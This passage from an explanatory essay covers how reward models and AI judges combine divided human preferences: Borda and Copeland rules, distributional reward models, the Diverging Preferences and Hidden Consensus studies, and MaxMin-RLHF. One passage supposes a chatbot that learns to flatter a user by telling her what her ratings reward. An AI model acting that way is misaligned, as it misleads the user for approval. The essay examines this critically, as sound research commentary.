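No set of three scores can match all these votes, so training finds the closest fit. It raises a reply's score if the reply wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the reply wins less often. Training stops when every reply's predicted average win rate equals its real one. B's real average is (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5%, which is also the average of its predicted rates, 63% and 82%. The averages for A and C are 55% and 22.5%. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, the scores must be in the same order as these averages.

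Ranking candidates by their average win rate is called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. From 100 voters, B would get 145 points, A 110 and C 45. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model follows the same rule when it combines the preferences of different people, provided it is trained on all the comparisons and can give each reply any score. Real reward models are trained on only a few comparisons per prompt and estimate the rest from similar text, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

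One argument for choosing B is that nobody ranks it last, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland candidates over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The influence of C, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. If the developer had not collected C, A would have beaten B by 55% to 45%. C is little more than a worse paraphrase of B, and language models often produce such near-copies. Whether A or B scores higher can therefore depend on which paraphrases the model happened to write.

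The Borda count also rewards annotators for lying. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 55%. An annotator would need to know a good deal about the other votes to plan this, but a group with a strong interest in the chatbot's answers might try.

Taking the majority vote for each pair before training would also put A first, since A wins both of its contests. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. In this example, reducing the votes to majority labels changes which reply the chatbot learns to write.

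Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same problem, because it still fits a difference in scores and contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, the model gives every reply an average score μ and a spread σ, and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then

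Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below the one in brackets.

One pair of replies can't reveal the spread, because a small gap between averages with a small spread can give the same chance of winning as a large gap with a large spread. The model has to learn the spread from a reply's results against different rivals. Suppose a reply with an average of 0 faces two rivals with averages of −1 and 1, each with a spread of 0.5. If the reply's own spread is also 0.5, it beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its spread is 3, it beats them 63% and 37% of the time. A reply that beats weak rivals only somewhat more often than strong ones probably divides people.

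The researchers tested this on Anthropic's judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, without labelling which was which. When they trained the model on only one kind of judgement, the replies explained 89% of the variation in the scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmfulness. When they mixed the two, this fell to 53%, which indicated that information affecting the judgements was missing.

A developer can use the spread to make a chatbot more cautious, by ranking replies by the low end of their score distributions. Suppose reply A has an average of 1 and a spread of 3, and reply B an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. A has the higher average, but the lowest 1% of its scores fall below −6.0, compared with −0.7 for B, so a cautious developer would choose B. In the researchers' tests, this method made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies. But it again favours bland replies,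 and the spread doesn't show who gave the low scores or whether they had a good reason.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied real splits in two large collections of preference pairs, MultiPref (which Jha also used) and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By that measure, annotators split on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

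The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and assigned causes to them. These were the most common, and a pair could have several:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
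| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply described what such a server does, while the other displayed a prompt for the user to enter a command.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but two replies can differ in length without that causing the disagreement. Three of the researchers independently classified some of the same pairs and reached a kappa of only 0.58 to 0.59, so the percentages are approximate. Errors are also too common to ignore, especially in HelpSteer2.

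Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and on every individual vote. For each test pair, they recorded the chance that the model gave to the reply it favoured. These are the averages for MultiPref:

| Annotators' answers | Model trained on majority labels | Model trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 79% | 67% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
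| Split | 80% | 66% |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

Both models were about as confident on split pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Keeping every vote lowered the model's confidence on all pairs but didn't help it identify the ones people disagree on. The gap of 0.41 for a 60% to 40% split assumes that the model can give each pair its own scores, but a real model has to recognise a divisive pair from the text. Bazaid and Zubiaga's classifiers had similar trouble recognising divisive Arabic comments.

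Predicting distributions helped somewhat in identifying divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues improved on Siththaranjan and colleagues' method by also using ties and the strength of people's preferences, and by accounting for the fact that someone who likes one reply will often like a similar one. Given one strongly split pair and one on which people agreed, their model would identify the split pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref, compared with 55% for the earlier method and 40% to 49% for ordinary reward models, which did no better than guessing. The improved model also predicted 66% of individual votes correctly, as well as the ordinary models did, compared with 53% for the earlier method. A developer could use such a model to choose pairs for a closer look, but it would still miss many divisive pairs.

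### AI judges pick a side

Zhang and colleagues also gave the MultiPref pairs to an AI judge that was allowed to declare a tie. It picked a winner on 73% of the pairs where people agreed and 74% of the pairs where they split. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often when people split (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

When annotators had split between a reply that did what the user asked and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test with unclear requests, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 points out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.9.

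Zhang and colleagues found the same bias in WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests. They used their reward model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts, then read them. On 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's AI judge always favored the reply that complied. On six others, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and it lost five times. The samples are small, and newer judges may behave differently. But a chatbot that refuses on principle, or asks for clarification instead of guessing, could lose points on such a test for a policy that many annotators prefer.

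Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. This makes the scores fairer, but the tests then don't show developers how their chatbots handle the most contested requests. Reporting those prompts separately, with people's votes beside the AI judge's verdicts, would be better.

### When several replies are acceptable

A comparison also forces annotators to choose one reply when they would be content with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three AI replies to a prompt was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none, and explained each decision. The study used 107 prompts based on local online discussions, and three participants judged the replies to each one.

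On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A developer who kept only the most accepted reply would discard another that most judges also accepted. On a prompt about how to show solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

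The 79% shows that people are often content with more than one reply, which is important in itself, but it can't show that the extra replies express distinct cultural points of view. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted the same number at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more replies agreed with the majority about as often as others did. This check is weak because each majority is based on three votes, including the person's own. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural points of view.

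Chua and colleagues' clearest example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If 60% of annotators choose 1957, a reward model learns to score that answer higher, although a reply that gives both dates and explains the difference would serve the reader best.

### What to do with a known split

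Developers can respond to disagreement about a reply in several ways, but they have to remove factual mistakes first. If one reply recommends 300 milligrams for a child and another recommends 30, the chatbot shouldn't present the doses as different points of view, ask the user which she prefers or put them to a vote, even if 40% of annotators chose the wrong dose. But when the scientific evidence is divided, a reply should describe that uncertainty, however the annotators voted.

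**Asking the user** suits unclear requests, such as the one about the database server, where the user knows what she meant and the annotators could only guess. But questions take time and effort to answer. A chatbot doesn't need to ask whether a user wants a long or a short answer about necklaces, because she can ask for more. Asking the woman who hardly sleeps what tone she prefers could add to her burden, although asking whether she is safe would be useful. A user also can't settle disputes about harm to other people, because someone who wants help to harass a colleague will choose the reply that complies.

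A chatbot can **present several views**, giving the main positions on a political or moral question or the different readings of an ambiguous one, as with Malaysia's independence. This makes replies longer, and annotators disagreed most about length. It can also avoid the question, leaving a user who asked for a recommendation to weigh the opinions herself. The more serious danger is false balance, in which a chatbot treats an error as equal to a fact because some annotators believed it.

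A chatbot could tailor its replies to each user, so that the student from a poorer family reads about the Pell Grant and others read about something else. But the chatbot would need to know the family's income, and guessing it from the student's postcode or way of writing may be intrusive and wrong. Tailoring to what users like can also turn into flattery. If the woman rates a reply highly because it says her manager was jealous of her, a chatbot that adapts to her ratings will give her more replies like it. Some decisions, such as whether a newspaper publishes a comment, can't be tailored to each person.

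**Protect the worst-off group.** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a method for a chatbot that has to serve everyone. An expectation-maximisation algorithm, like the one Dawid and Skene used, sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. The chatbot then learns to maximise

the lowest group's average score − β × drift from the original chatbot

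(β here sets the strength of the penalty, so a higher value restrains the training more.) Suppose 80% of users would rate Reply A at 9 and Reply B at 6, while the other 20% would rate A at 1 and B at 5. A has the higher average, 7.4 to 5.8. The lowest group score is 1 for A and 5 for B, so this method chooses B.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the problem on film reviews. The majority in their data wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and hardly cared about tone. A chatbot trained with a single reward model learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short. They report better results with their own method, but this conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short. They also prove that a single reward model must fall short of what a group wants, and that the shortfall grows as the group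 becomes smaller and its preferences more unusual. They call this an impossibility result, but no single chatbot, including one trained with their method, can fully satisfy two groups that want opposite things.

One objection is that a tiny group with extreme views can decide the outcome for everybody, and the algorithm can't distinguish a vulnerable minority from a few people who misunderstood the instructions. Another is that the method compares scores between groups, even though the votes don't put those scores on a common scale. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change its predicted choices, but the group would almost never count as the worst off. The developer therefore has to decide what makes 3 points from one group equal to 3 from another.

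**Developers might as well choose a voting rule deliberately and openly**, because Bradley-Terry training already applies one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, should help settle who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. For the three replies to the woman, a developer who wants the majority to win each contest would choose A, and one who wants a broadly acceptable compromise would choose B. Stating the rule would let outsiders debate it, which is difficult while it is hidden in a loss function.

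Every rule for combining annotators' rankings has problems. If a third of annotators rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so every reply loses to another. A company could also try several rules and publish the result it wanted, unless it commits to a rule before it sees the votes.

The rule also matters less if the wrong people are voting. MultiPref's experts and crowd workers sometimes chose opposite winners, and neither group was a representative sample of the public. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the weight given to each group's preferences should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Such a council would be too slow and expensive to convene for every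 disagreement about length or formatting. It makes more sense for a few general policies that apply to millions of replies, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request.
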